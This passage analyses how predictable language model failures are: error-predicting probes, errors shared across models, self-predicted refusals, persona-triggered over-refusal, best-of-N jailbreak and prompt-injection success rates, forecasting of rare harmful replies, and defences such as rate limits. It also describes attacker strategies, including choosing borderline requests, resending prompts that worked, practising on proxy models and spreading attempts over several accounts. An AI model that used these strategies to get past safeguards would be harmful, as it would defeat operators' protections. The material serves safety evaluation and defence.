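There is also less pressure on a model's errors to become unpredictable. When only two answers are possible, a program that can recognise where it is usually wrong can give the other answer. With an open question, knowing that gpt-oss-20b usually fails when the fraction is 2/7 isn't enough for anyone, including the model, to work out that the answer is 24.

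### Predicting an error before the model answers

A model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it reads a prompt. A probe is a simple formula trained to predict something from them. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a mathematics or coding problem correctly, using only the activations from before it wrote its first word. They compared the probes with two predictors that use only the text. One uses the question's length, and the other uses its words, with more weight on rare ones.

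Each predictor's score is its AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen question the model gets wrong than to a randomly chosen question the model gets right. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. For the small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which got 72% of the mathematics questions right, the probe scored 0.84, word counts 0.64 and length 0.61.

AUROC isn't a failure rate, so estimating the exploitability gap from it requires a rough conversion. If we assume that the risk scores of failed and successful questions follow two bell curves of the same width, we can estimate how often the model fails on the tenth of questions with the highest scores. The table gives these estimates for gpt-oss-20b on mathematics, where a question counts as a failure if the majority answer over five tries is wrong.

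| Reasoning effort | Overall failure rate | AUROC, word counts | AUROC, probe | Estimated failure rate in the riskiest tenth, word counts | The same, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 13.4% | 0.68 | 0.78 | 31% | 45% |
| Medium | 8.6% | 0.63 | 0.70 | 17% | 23% |
| High | 8.0% | 0.58 | 0.64 | 12% | 16% |

At low effort, a filter that only counts words would more than double the failure rate. At high effort, the same kind of filter raises it by only about half. More reasoning removed some of the errors and made the rest harder to predict, at least for simple formulas. A small neural network that read the same activations still scored 0.76 at high effort, which by the same conversion means a failure rate of about 27% in the riskiest tenth. (The scores are averages over three sets of questions, one of which has only 30, so small differences between them mean little.)

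On coding problems, the text was nearly as informative as the activations for some models. The highest score was 0.86 for word counts and 0.91 for a probe.

The probe is less useful to an attacker than its scores suggest. Anyone who has gpt-oss-20b's activations has a copy of the model and can run it on the question, which takes longer but gives the actual outcome. With a private model, only the operator sees the activations and can use them to choose which model should answer. Lugoloobi and colleagues did this on a standard set of mathematics problems and matched the accuracy of the best option, 92%, at about 70% lower cost. A prompter without a copy of the model has only the text, so the word-count columns are a better guide to their exploitability gap.

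A prompter might also choose prompts by their own sense of what is hard. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this with contest problems whose difficulty was known from students' results. The probes predicted the students' difficulty ratings well, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but predicted the model's own success rate much less well, at 0.40 to 0.64. As gpt-oss-20b reasoned for longer, the probe's predictions of its failures matched the problems students found hard less and less. Choosing the problems that people find hardest is therefore a less effective way to find failures in stronger models.

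In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested whether such predictions carry over to new kinds of question. They trained probes on trivia questions for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained other predictors on a numerical summary of the question's text from a separate OpenAI model, and asked each model how confident it was.

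On new trivia questions, the best text-based predictor did slightly better than the probe. On other factual questions, such as which country a city is in or when a politician was born, the probe beat every alternative by 4 to 22 AUROC points (on a 100-point scale). A prompter who has recorded enough of a model's answers to one kind of question can therefore predict its errors on that kind without access to its activations. Access helps more on kinds of questions the predictor hasn't seen.

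None of these methods, when trained on trivia, could predict errors on school mathematics problems. The mathematics errors were not necessarily random, because Lugoloobi and colleagues predicted such errors with probes trained on mathematics.

### How surprising the prompt is

A model also assigns a probability to each token of the prompt as it reads. The surprisal of a token is

−log₂ P(token | the tokens before it)

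so a token to which the model gave a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025), in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, used surprisal and related measures to predict when seven small models would misread figurative language. The models had to say, for example, whether an idiom was meant literally, or whether "Washington" stood for the American government.

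They scored their predictors by F1, which combines the share of flagged prompts that really fail with the share of failures that get flagged. This score depends heavily on how often the model fails. If the failure rate is q, a filter that flags every prompt has an F1 of

2q / (1 + q)

On one of the five datasets, the surprisal-based predictor and all the standard predictors scored 98.9% for Llama-3.2-1B. Flagging every prompt would give the same score if the model failed on about 98% of them, so the score is not evidence that the predictors can tell which prompts will fail.

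The results for larger models are more informative. On the same dataset, the standard predictors had an F1 score of 0 for Qwen2.5-14B because they caught no errors. The surprisal measures reached 33.5%, or 40.4% when Mi and colleagues identified the tricky phrase for the predictor. Still, flagging every prompt would score 33% if the model failed on a fifth of them, so a baseline of 0 is easy to beat. On other datasets, the scores for this model were mostly lower. Surprisal probably contains some information about errors, but we can't determine from F1 alone how far a prompter could use it to raise the failure rate.

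This method needs less access than a probe because it uses only the token probabilities, but many commercial services restrict even those. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) got probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each step from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and left out Claude models because they gave none.

Thoria and colleagues predicted failure from the probabilities of the reply instead of those of the prompt. In some of their 23 combinations of model and test, the first part of the reasoning predicted failure better than all of it. They say this happens because the model settles on a wrong approach early and may then reach the same wrong answer every time. An operator who takes a majority vote over several replies won't catch such an error, and a prompter who has found one can expect it to recur.

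Activations from the reasoning can also help, though perhaps not by much. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe on activations 48 tokens into the reasoning had an AUROC of 0.758, only 0.049 higher than a baseline that already included the activations from the end of the prompt. The test had 412 answers, of which only 45 were wrong.

Asking the model for its confidence requires no special access, but the answers can be badly misleading. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models, which tended to judge an author's age by how formal the writing was. On an item whose style was designed to point to the wrong author, the models that made this error most severely stated 73–88% confidence. For five of the six models, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher when the model was wrong. This was a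 small case study, but it suggests that a prompter could easily try selecting texts whose style doesn't match their author.

### Whether different models fail on the same questions

Someone who can't get a copy of a private model can still try prompts on a free one. This helps if the two models tend to fail on the same prompts, and there is good evidence that they do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. If that trend continues, a free model's failures will better predict a private model's failures as both models improve.

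*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the features of writing systems. All four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them (5.7%). If their errors were independent, the models would have needed error rates of about 49% to produce that many shared errors, which is close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the outcomes of 568 questions, and their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. The high figures are weaker evidence of shared blind spots than they seem, because some correlation is inevitable when forecasters face the same outcomes. For example, two people who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular weakness.

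*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) gives a better idea of how much a prompter loses by practising on a model other than the target. Fifteen small models made rough numerical estimates for 529 questions. The correlation between the errors of two answers was 0.906 when they came from the same model and 0.591 when they came from different models. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others. Mistakes in the answer key would also make models appear to fail together, but removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers hardly changed the shared errors.

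In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) gave 24 models 500 multiple-choice questions and looked for groups of questions that models got right or wrong together, beyond what differences in question difficulty would explain. After overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, which depended mostly on one model, Llama-3.2-1B. It answered "A" in 81% of its replies, and when the right answer was another letter, its accuracy fell below the 25% expected from guessing.

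Someone who writes a multiple-choice question can make Llama-3.2-1B do worse than chance by not putting the right answer first, which is about as simple as a prompt filter can be. This wouldn't work on Gemma-2-9B, which was about equally accurate whichever letter the right answer had.

To cancel the letter preference, Ali moved the options around and counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in every position. The remaining effect was barely significant and depended largely on pairs of near-identical models, such as Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini. This is consistent with the evidence that models fail together, because Ali had deliberately removed the effect of difficulty. A prompter has no reason to do that. A question that several models get wrong is a good one to try on another model, even if its difficulty is the only reason they fail together. In an analysis that Ali chose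 after seeing the data, agreement with two larger models flagged the errors of Qwen2.5-7B better than 100 of its own answers to the same question did.

Ali also looked for groups of questions that fail together within a single model, by asking it the same questions 30 to 100 times. When every answer used its own random numbers, Ali detected no tendency for questions to go wrong on the same pass, though the test would probably have missed a link between only a few questions. Still, this part of a model's behaviour comes closest to von Mises' ideal, because a prompter can predict which questions are risky but not on which pass one of them will go wrong.

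### Asking a model whether it will refuse

A prompter can ask a model whether it will refuse a request. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, tried this with 300 requests on sensitive topics such as weapons, fraud and self-harm. The requests ranged from plainly harmless (Level 1) to plainly harmful (Level 5), and each had three wordings. The model first predicted whether it would refuse, then received the request in a new conversation with no record of its prediction.

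The predictions were right 95.7% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 93.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 88.9% for GPT-5.2 and 80.0% for Llama 3.1 405B. To judge these figures, we need to know how often each model refused. Gondil doesn't list the overall refusal rates, but we can work them out approximately from the other statistics for three of the models. (The figures for Llama are inconsistent with each other.)

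| Model | Share of requests refused | Accuracy of always predicting "no refusal" | Accuracy of the model's predictions | Refusal rate when the model predicts a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 24% | about 76% | 95.7% | about 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | about 27% | about 73% | 93.0% | about 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | about 39% | about 61% | 88.9% | about 87% |

All three models did much better than the base rate. The last column shows what a prompter could do with the predictions. Sending only the requests that Sonnet 4.5 predicts it will refuse would raise its refusal rate from 24% to 92%, but would require one extra query per request.

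A reader could predict the refusals nearly as well from the requests alone, without asking the model. Gondil reports that the refusal rate was 0.3% at Level 3 and 57% at Level 4. If we assume that the models almost never refused at Levels 1 and 2 and almost always did at Level 5, the rule "predict a refusal at Levels 4 and 5" would be right about 93% of the time. That is as accurate as Sonnet 4's predictions and slightly less accurate than Sonnet 4.5's.

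*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) suggests that a model has no special advantage in predicting its own behaviour. Frontier models predicted themselves no better than small models did, and their predictions fitted the small models' behaviour about as well as their own. The tests covered behaviours such as flattery and cheating on tasks, but not refusals. If the finding extends to refusals, a prompter could use a different model to predict the target's refusals, and the target's operator would see nothing unusual.

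A model should refuse the requests at Level 5, so a high refusal rate there doesn't mean a high failure rate. If it should also refuse everything at Level 4, it fails on about 43% of those requests. Someone looking for harmful compliance would then choose requests from Level 4 over the more blatant ones at Level 5.

Measured accuracy also depends on what counts as a refusal. Gondil included partial refusals, in which a model declines one part of a request and helps with another. When only full refusals counted, GPT-5.2's accuracy dropped from 88.9% to 56.8%.

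### Near the boundary

The predictions were much less accurate for requests that a model sometimes refused. For requests it refused occasionally, but less than half the time, accuracy was 77.8% for Sonnet 4.5 and 66.0% for GPT-5.2, compared with 98.8% and 96.4% for requests it almost never refused.

The design explains much of this drop. With three wordings of each request, a model that refuses a request inconsistently refuses either one or two of them. A model that makes the same prediction for all three wordings can therefore be right at most two times out of three, or 66.7%. GPT-5.2 did no better than this. Sonnet 4.5 scored about 11 points above that limit, so it could partly predict which wordings would lead to a refusal.

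Gondil also found almost no requests with refusal rates between 40% and 60%, and concluded that models are rarely undecided. But with three wordings, the observed rate can normally be only 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so hardly any request could have landed in that range. If a model had a 50% chance of refusing a request each time, then a quarter of the time it would refuse all three wordings or none, and look consistent. Otherwise, the rate would be 1/3 or 2/3. GPT-5.2 had mixed results on 75 requests, which is the number we would expect from 100 requests that each had a 50% chance of refusal every time.

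The model normally received each wording only once, so the design also cannot distinguish chance from the effect of wording, which a prompter could learn to exploit.

Some models' confidence ratings show which of their predictions are doubtful. Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest confidence rating to 85% of its predictions, and 98.3% of those were right. But 80% of GPT-5.2's wrong predictions also had the highest rating, and Llama's most confident predictions were slightly less accurate than its predictions overall. An operator using such ratings as risk scores would have to check them separately for each model.

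### Adding a persona to a harmless request

Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, studied refusals of requests they considered harmless. They asked 16 open models to classify texts as a certain kind of person would, such as a Muslim person or a woman, using 15 of these personas, three tasks and nine wordings. The models refused 1.4% of prompts about whether one sentence follows from another, 5.6% of those about politeness and 14.7% of those about offensiveness. The refusal rate depended most on the model. On offensiveness, Llama2-13B refused 87% of prompts and Qwen2.5-32B refused none.

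In their statistical analysis, the task came second, the persona third and the wording last. This ranking averages over all the models, while a prompter usually faces only one. A third of the prompts left the form of the answer open, and the rest told the model to reply with just a label. Here are the refusal rates on the offensiveness task for four of the models:

| Model | No persona | With a persona | With a persona and an open answer format |
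|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 9.4% | 23.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 0% | 17.3% | 52.0% |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.03% | 13.2% | 39.7% |
| Llama2-13B | 75.0% | 87.4% | 74.3% |

Gemma2-9B refused 39.7% of the persona prompts with an open format. These made up a third of all persona prompts and account for nearly all of its 13.2% refusal rate on them. The same is true of Qwen1.5-32B. For these two models, a refusal required both a persona and an open format, so a filter based on only one of these features would miss much of the effect. The open format made Llama2-13B refuse less often. Averaging over models partly cancels these opposite effects, which helps explain why wording ranked last.

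Refusal rates also differed by persona. Averaged over models and tasks, the rate was 14.7% for a Black person, 12.3% for a white person and 4.2% for an able-bodied person. Some of these refusals are arguably reasonable, such as declining to guess what a Black person would find offensive. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues identified refusals by searching for stock phrases, which can miscount them.

The refusals of Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5-32B and Gemma2-9B are far from a collective, because selecting prompts by persona and answer format changes how often these models refuse. Newer Llama and Qwen models refused far less often, while newer Gemma models refused more. Qwen2.5-32B didn't refuse any prompts in the three tasks, so its record is trivially a collective with a limiting frequency of 0, but only for classification prompts like these.

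## Why random failures can still be exploited by repeated attempts

Suppose a model complies with 1% of the harmful requests that people send it, and no filter raises this rate. The failures form a collective, and the exploitability gap is zero. Yet someone who sends 100 harmful requests will probably get an answer to at least one of them. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n attempts is

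1 − 0.99ⁿ

This is 63% for 100 attempts and reaches 99% at 459.

Von Mises' criterion guarantees that repeated attempts raise the chance of a failure. Probabilities multiply in a collective, so if a model fails 1% of the time and we cut the outcome sequence into blocks of 100, the share of blocks without a failure tends to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The other 63% contain at least one. The criterion limits what a person can gain by choosing prompts, but not the failure rate itself. A model that complied at random with half of all harmful requests would also meet it.

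Persistence doesn't help von Mises' gambler because every losing bet costs money, and at fair odds the losses cancel out the wins. A prompter's failed attempts can cost very little, and one success may be worth far more than all of them together. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so an attempt with 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output costs 2.8 cents. The table applies these prices to some made-up failure rates.

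| Failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts | Attempts needed for a 99% chance | Cost of those attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 459 | $13 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 4,603 | $129 |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 46,050 | $1,289 |

### Sending one prompt many times

These figures are based on the assumption that every attempt has the same, independent chance of success. Whether that holds for someone who keeps sending the same prompt depends on what is unpredictable. It can be which prompts the model fails on, or which tries of a given prompt make it fail.

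In each row of the next table, the average failure rate is 1%. The second column gives the chance of at least one failure when someone draws one prompt at random from ordinary traffic and sends it 100 times.

| How the risk is spread | One random prompt, 100 times | 100 different random prompts | The riskiest prompt, once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails on 1% of tries | 63% | 63% | 1% |
| Running example: 2% of prompts fail on 30% of tries, the rest on 0.41% | 35% | 63% | 30% |
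| 1% of prompts always fail, the rest never do | 1% | 63% | 100% |

Uneven risk across prompts makes selection more effective and repetition less effective. If a prompt fails on a share q of tries, the chance of at least one failure in 100 tries is 1 − (1 − q)¹⁰⁰. This function is concave, so equal increases in q add less and less. Raising q from 0 to 0.41% adds 34 percentage points, raising it from 0.41% to 1% adds another 30, and raising it from 1% to 30% adds only 37. Compared with an even 1% risk, the chance of at least one failure in the running example is therefore 30 points lower for 98% of the prompts and 37 points higher for the other 2%.

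In all three cases, 100 tries at a random prompt produce one failure on average. The same number of tries at a fraction problem produces about 30, but an attacker may need only one.

The last column assumes that someone can recognise the riskiest prompts. If a secret key determines which 1% of prompts always fail, an outsider can't identify those prompts by reading them.

### Sending a failed prompt again

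An outsider can remember which prompts have failed. The rule "take a prompt if it has failed before" is admissible because it uses only the earlier record and the new prompt. The rule selects nothing when every prompt is fresh, so a model's failures can look patternless in every test on fresh prompts and still be exploited by this rule. If the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, every prompt the rule selects will fail. An outsider needs about 100 different prompts to find the first failure and can then repeat it at will.

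When replies vary, the rule gains less. In the running example, 60% of failures are on fraction problems, so a prompt that has just failed will fail again with probability

0.60 × 30% + 0.40 × 0.41% ≈ 18%

With even risk, the probability is still 1%.

A developer can find out which case applies by running the same test twice and comparing the two lists of failed prompts. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) calculates the overlap for lists of difficult training prompts: a prompt that gets onto each list with probability q gets onto both with probability q² and onto at least one with probability 2q − q². With one try per prompt in each test, about 0.5% of the prompts on at least one list would be on both if every prompt were equally likely to fail. The overlap would be 10% in the running example and 100% if each prompt always or never fails. According to the same paper, estimating the overlap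 directly from measured pass rates gives too high a figure, because some of the measured differences between prompts are luck.

Resending a prompt that has worked is useful only if each further success is worth something. Someone who wanted one piece of forbidden information has it after the model's first failure. But a customer who finds wording that makes a shop's chatbot grant a refund can use it again, and so can everyone they tell.

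### How quickly persistence pays off with real models

Real models are more likely to fail on some prompts than others, as Broadwater and Broadwater's repeated tries with Qwen 2.5 7B showed. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 shows the same pattern in tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in something an AI agent reads, such as an email. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios in which Opus 5 operated a computer. With extended thinking and no added safeguards, 0.54% of the attempts succeeded. If the risk had been the same in every scenario, about nine would have had at least one success, but only one did. About 7.5% of attempts succeeded in that scenario, so an attacker who knew to choose it would succeed 14 times as often as average. In 40 coding scenarios, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, and the successes occurred in 13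 scenarios instead of the expected 27. The attacker adapted its attempts, so those within a scenario may have resembled one another, which would also concentrate the successes in fewer scenarios.

A formula that assumes every attempt is equally likely to succeed can be accurate for a few attempts but badly wrong for many. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong injections against that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. A constant 4.7% chance would predict 38% within ten attempts, which is close to the reported rate, but 99% within 100. The actual rate is lower because the easy targets are compromised early, so most later attempts are against much harder ones.

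*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains how the chance of avoiding failure falls with repeated attempts. For any one prompt, the chance of getting through n attempts without a failure shrinks exponentially with n. The average over many prompts can shrink much more slowly, as a power of n, because some prompts have a very low risk of failure on each attempt. The long-run success of repeated attempts therefore depends on how many prompts are nearly safe, whereas an attacker who chooses prompts relies on the few riskiest.

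Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this into a forecast. They assume that the success rates of different harmful requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, and mean α/(α + β). The share of requests that withstand n attempts is then

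B(α, β + n) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function, as *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) also derives for problems that a model tries to solve. For large n, this share falls in proportion to 1/n^α.

If α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, the average success rate is 1% and about 78% of requests withstand 100 attempts. Making ten times as many attempts multiplies this share by about 10^(−0.1), or 0.79, so roughly 62% withstand 1,000. If every request had the same 1% risk per attempt, practically none would withstand 1,000.

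Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of less than 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler baseline. They also found that a ranking based on single attempts can reverse when attempts are repeated. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack method did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A developer who compares attacks or models by their single-attempt success rates may therefore prepare for the wrong one.

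The average failure rate still matters when failures are uneven. On a public injection benchmark, Anthropic found that a single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often (3.1%) than 15 attempts against Opus 5 (2.0%). In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model yet on that benchmark.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

Many different users can produce the same effect as one persistent attacker. If 100,000 people each send one prompt with a failure probability of 0.003%, the chance that at least one prompt fails is 95%. In general, for prompts with failure probabilities q₁, q₂, …, qₙ, it is

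1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ)

A test of 1,000 such prompts would most likely find nothing.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this risk without waiting for a failure. They measure q for each test prompt, either by sampling many replies or by calculating the probability of a specific harmful reply from the model's token probabilities. They then extrapolate from the ten highest values using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict floods worse than any on record.

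Their method assumes that −ln q, where q is the failure probability of the riskiest prompt in n, shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose q is 0.01% for the riskiest prompt in 100 and 0.1% for the riskiest in 1,000. Then −ln q has dropped by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it drops by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in n, q is about 0.56% for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 2% for the riskiest in 100,000.

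Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and tested them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before safety training. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all settings, their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. When they used 1,000 prompts to forecast the chance of at least one harmful reply, they were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for the simpler method. This chance was sometimes high even though no single prompt had a high risk.

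A factor of 20 is a large error, but a test that finds no failures gives a developer only an upper bound, not an estimate. The more serious limitation is that Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts and the later ones come from the same distribution. Their simulated attackers don't adapt. A real attacker who learns that one kind of prompt works will send more of it, which changes the distribution, so the forecast no longer applies.

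### A kind of prompt missing from the test

The forecast can also fail when nobody changes the stream. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) considers a rare kind of prompt that is much riskier than the rest. If one prompt in 100 million is of this kind, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion later prompts will contain about a hundred. The ten highest test scores then describe only the common prompts. If these scores carry little information about the scores on rare prompts, no forecasting method that uses only common prompts can succeed.

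Forecasts were also too low on real prompts for all eleven models tested. These were prompts that users had sent to chatbots and that were labeled as toxic in a dataset. Each prompt's score was the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose to train the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. At each step, the training program randomly splits a set of prompts into a small test set and a large set that represents later use. It forecasts the highest risks in the large set from the small one, then adjusts the model to reduce the error. A model could also reduce the error by becoming riskier on the test prompts. In one run, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. They therefore normally block any adjustment meant to raise a prompt's risk.

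In the main experiment, the small model Qwen3-0.6B had to keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so about 87% of test sets of 44 prompts contained none. Training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, while training that simply lowered the risk reduced it by a factor of less than 6. In a second experiment, an agent crossed a grid where about 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps. Training reduced the error there by a factor of 14, no better than ordinary training for a higher score.

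The method needs examples of the rare kind of prompt during training, and Schwarzer and Niekum tested it only on kinds it had trained on. It can make a known rare weakness easier to forecast from small tests, but neither the training nor the forecast covers a kind of prompt that nobody has thought of. Large tests also miss the kinds of prompt they don't include. After an AI assistant withstood 6,000 attempted injections, the programmer Willison (2026) warned that this was no guarantee against a more sophisticated approach. If the attempts were independent draws from one kind of attack, 6,000 without a success would put that kind's success rate below about 0.05%, but would put no limit on the rate for another kind.

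### Making failed attempts cost more

An operator can make failed attempts expensive, as losing bets are for a gambler, by charging more per attempt. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability q, a success costs c/q on average. With a failure rate of 1%, an attack worth $1,000 stops being profitable when an attempt costs more than $10, which is over 350 times the 2.8 cents calculated above. Ordinary users would have to pay that price too. Cutting the failure rate from 1% to 0.01% raises the attacker's average cost per success as much as a hundredfold price increase would, without charging other users more, although a stricter model may refuse more harmless requests.

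Rate limits inconvenience ordinary users less, because few of them send hundreds of similar requests. With a limit of ten attempts a day, one account needs 46 days to make 459 attempts, but an attacker with 46 accounts can make them in one day. Limits also do little against an injection hidden on a public web page, because every agent that reads the page gives the attacker another attempt.

Anthropic points out that repeated attempts also make detection more likely. Suppose an operator notices each unsuccessful attempt with probability d and closes the account. The chance that the attacker succeeds before losing the account is

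q / (q + (1 − q) × d)

With q at 1% and d at 10%, the attacker's chance of success is about 9%, however patient they are. Someone with ten accounts would still have a 62% chance, so the measure depends on how hard it is to open new accounts. It can also harm honest users, since a person who keeps rewording a harmless request after a refusal may look like an attacker.

### Fixed replies or random ones

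An operator could instead give the same reply every time someone sends the same prompt. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied this for image classifiers in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. If a classifier draws new random noise for each attempt and is right with probability p, it classifies the same image correctly N times in a row with probability p^N. If it draws its noise once and keeps it, it is right all N times with probability p. Lucas and colleagues call the difference the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. In their experiments with randomised smoothing, the random version's accuracy fell as an attacker resubmitted the same image, while the fixed version's stayed the same.

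Fixing a language model's reply to a prompt only stops an attacker from retrying that exact text. The attacker can change a word, and if each new wording has its own 1% chance of causing a failure, the probability that at least one of 100 wordings succeeds is again 63%. Fixed replies also prevent honest users from getting a better answer by sending the same prompt again.

Designers sometimes add randomness to a model to hinder attackers who practise. Yang (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, gives the example of a spammer who guesses which features a filter looks at and removes them from the message. Yang added randomness to both the training and the use of models, which made them more robust on spam and network-intrusion data. Lucas and colleagues also saw some benefit in one case, where attackers had full access to an image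 classifier that cleaned up its inputs. Its accuracy was 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 88% with random noise, but alternating between just three patterns did as well as random noise.

Attackers can adapt to randomness. In the simulations reported in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018), random answers misled a naive attacker, but an attacker who repeated every probe and discarded those with inconsistent answers raised their success rate by 16.7%. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) adds that even an enormous number of possible random choices may not help much, because an input that works against a moderate number of them will often work against the rest.

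Whether fixed or random failures are safer depends on how many successes an attacker needs. Suppose a fixed model always fails on the same 1% of prompts, while a random model fails on 1% of tries at every prompt. An attacker who needs one success on a particular prompt, and gains nothing by rewording it, has a 1% chance in 100 tries against the fixed model and a 63% chance against the random one. An attacker who wants 100 successes and can use any prompt needs about 199 tries against the fixed model, about 100 to find a prompt that works and 99 to resend it, but about 10,000 against the random one. Fixed replies therefore suit an operator guarding a single secret, if rewordings get the same reply, while random replies suit a shop that loses a little money on each wrongly granted refund.
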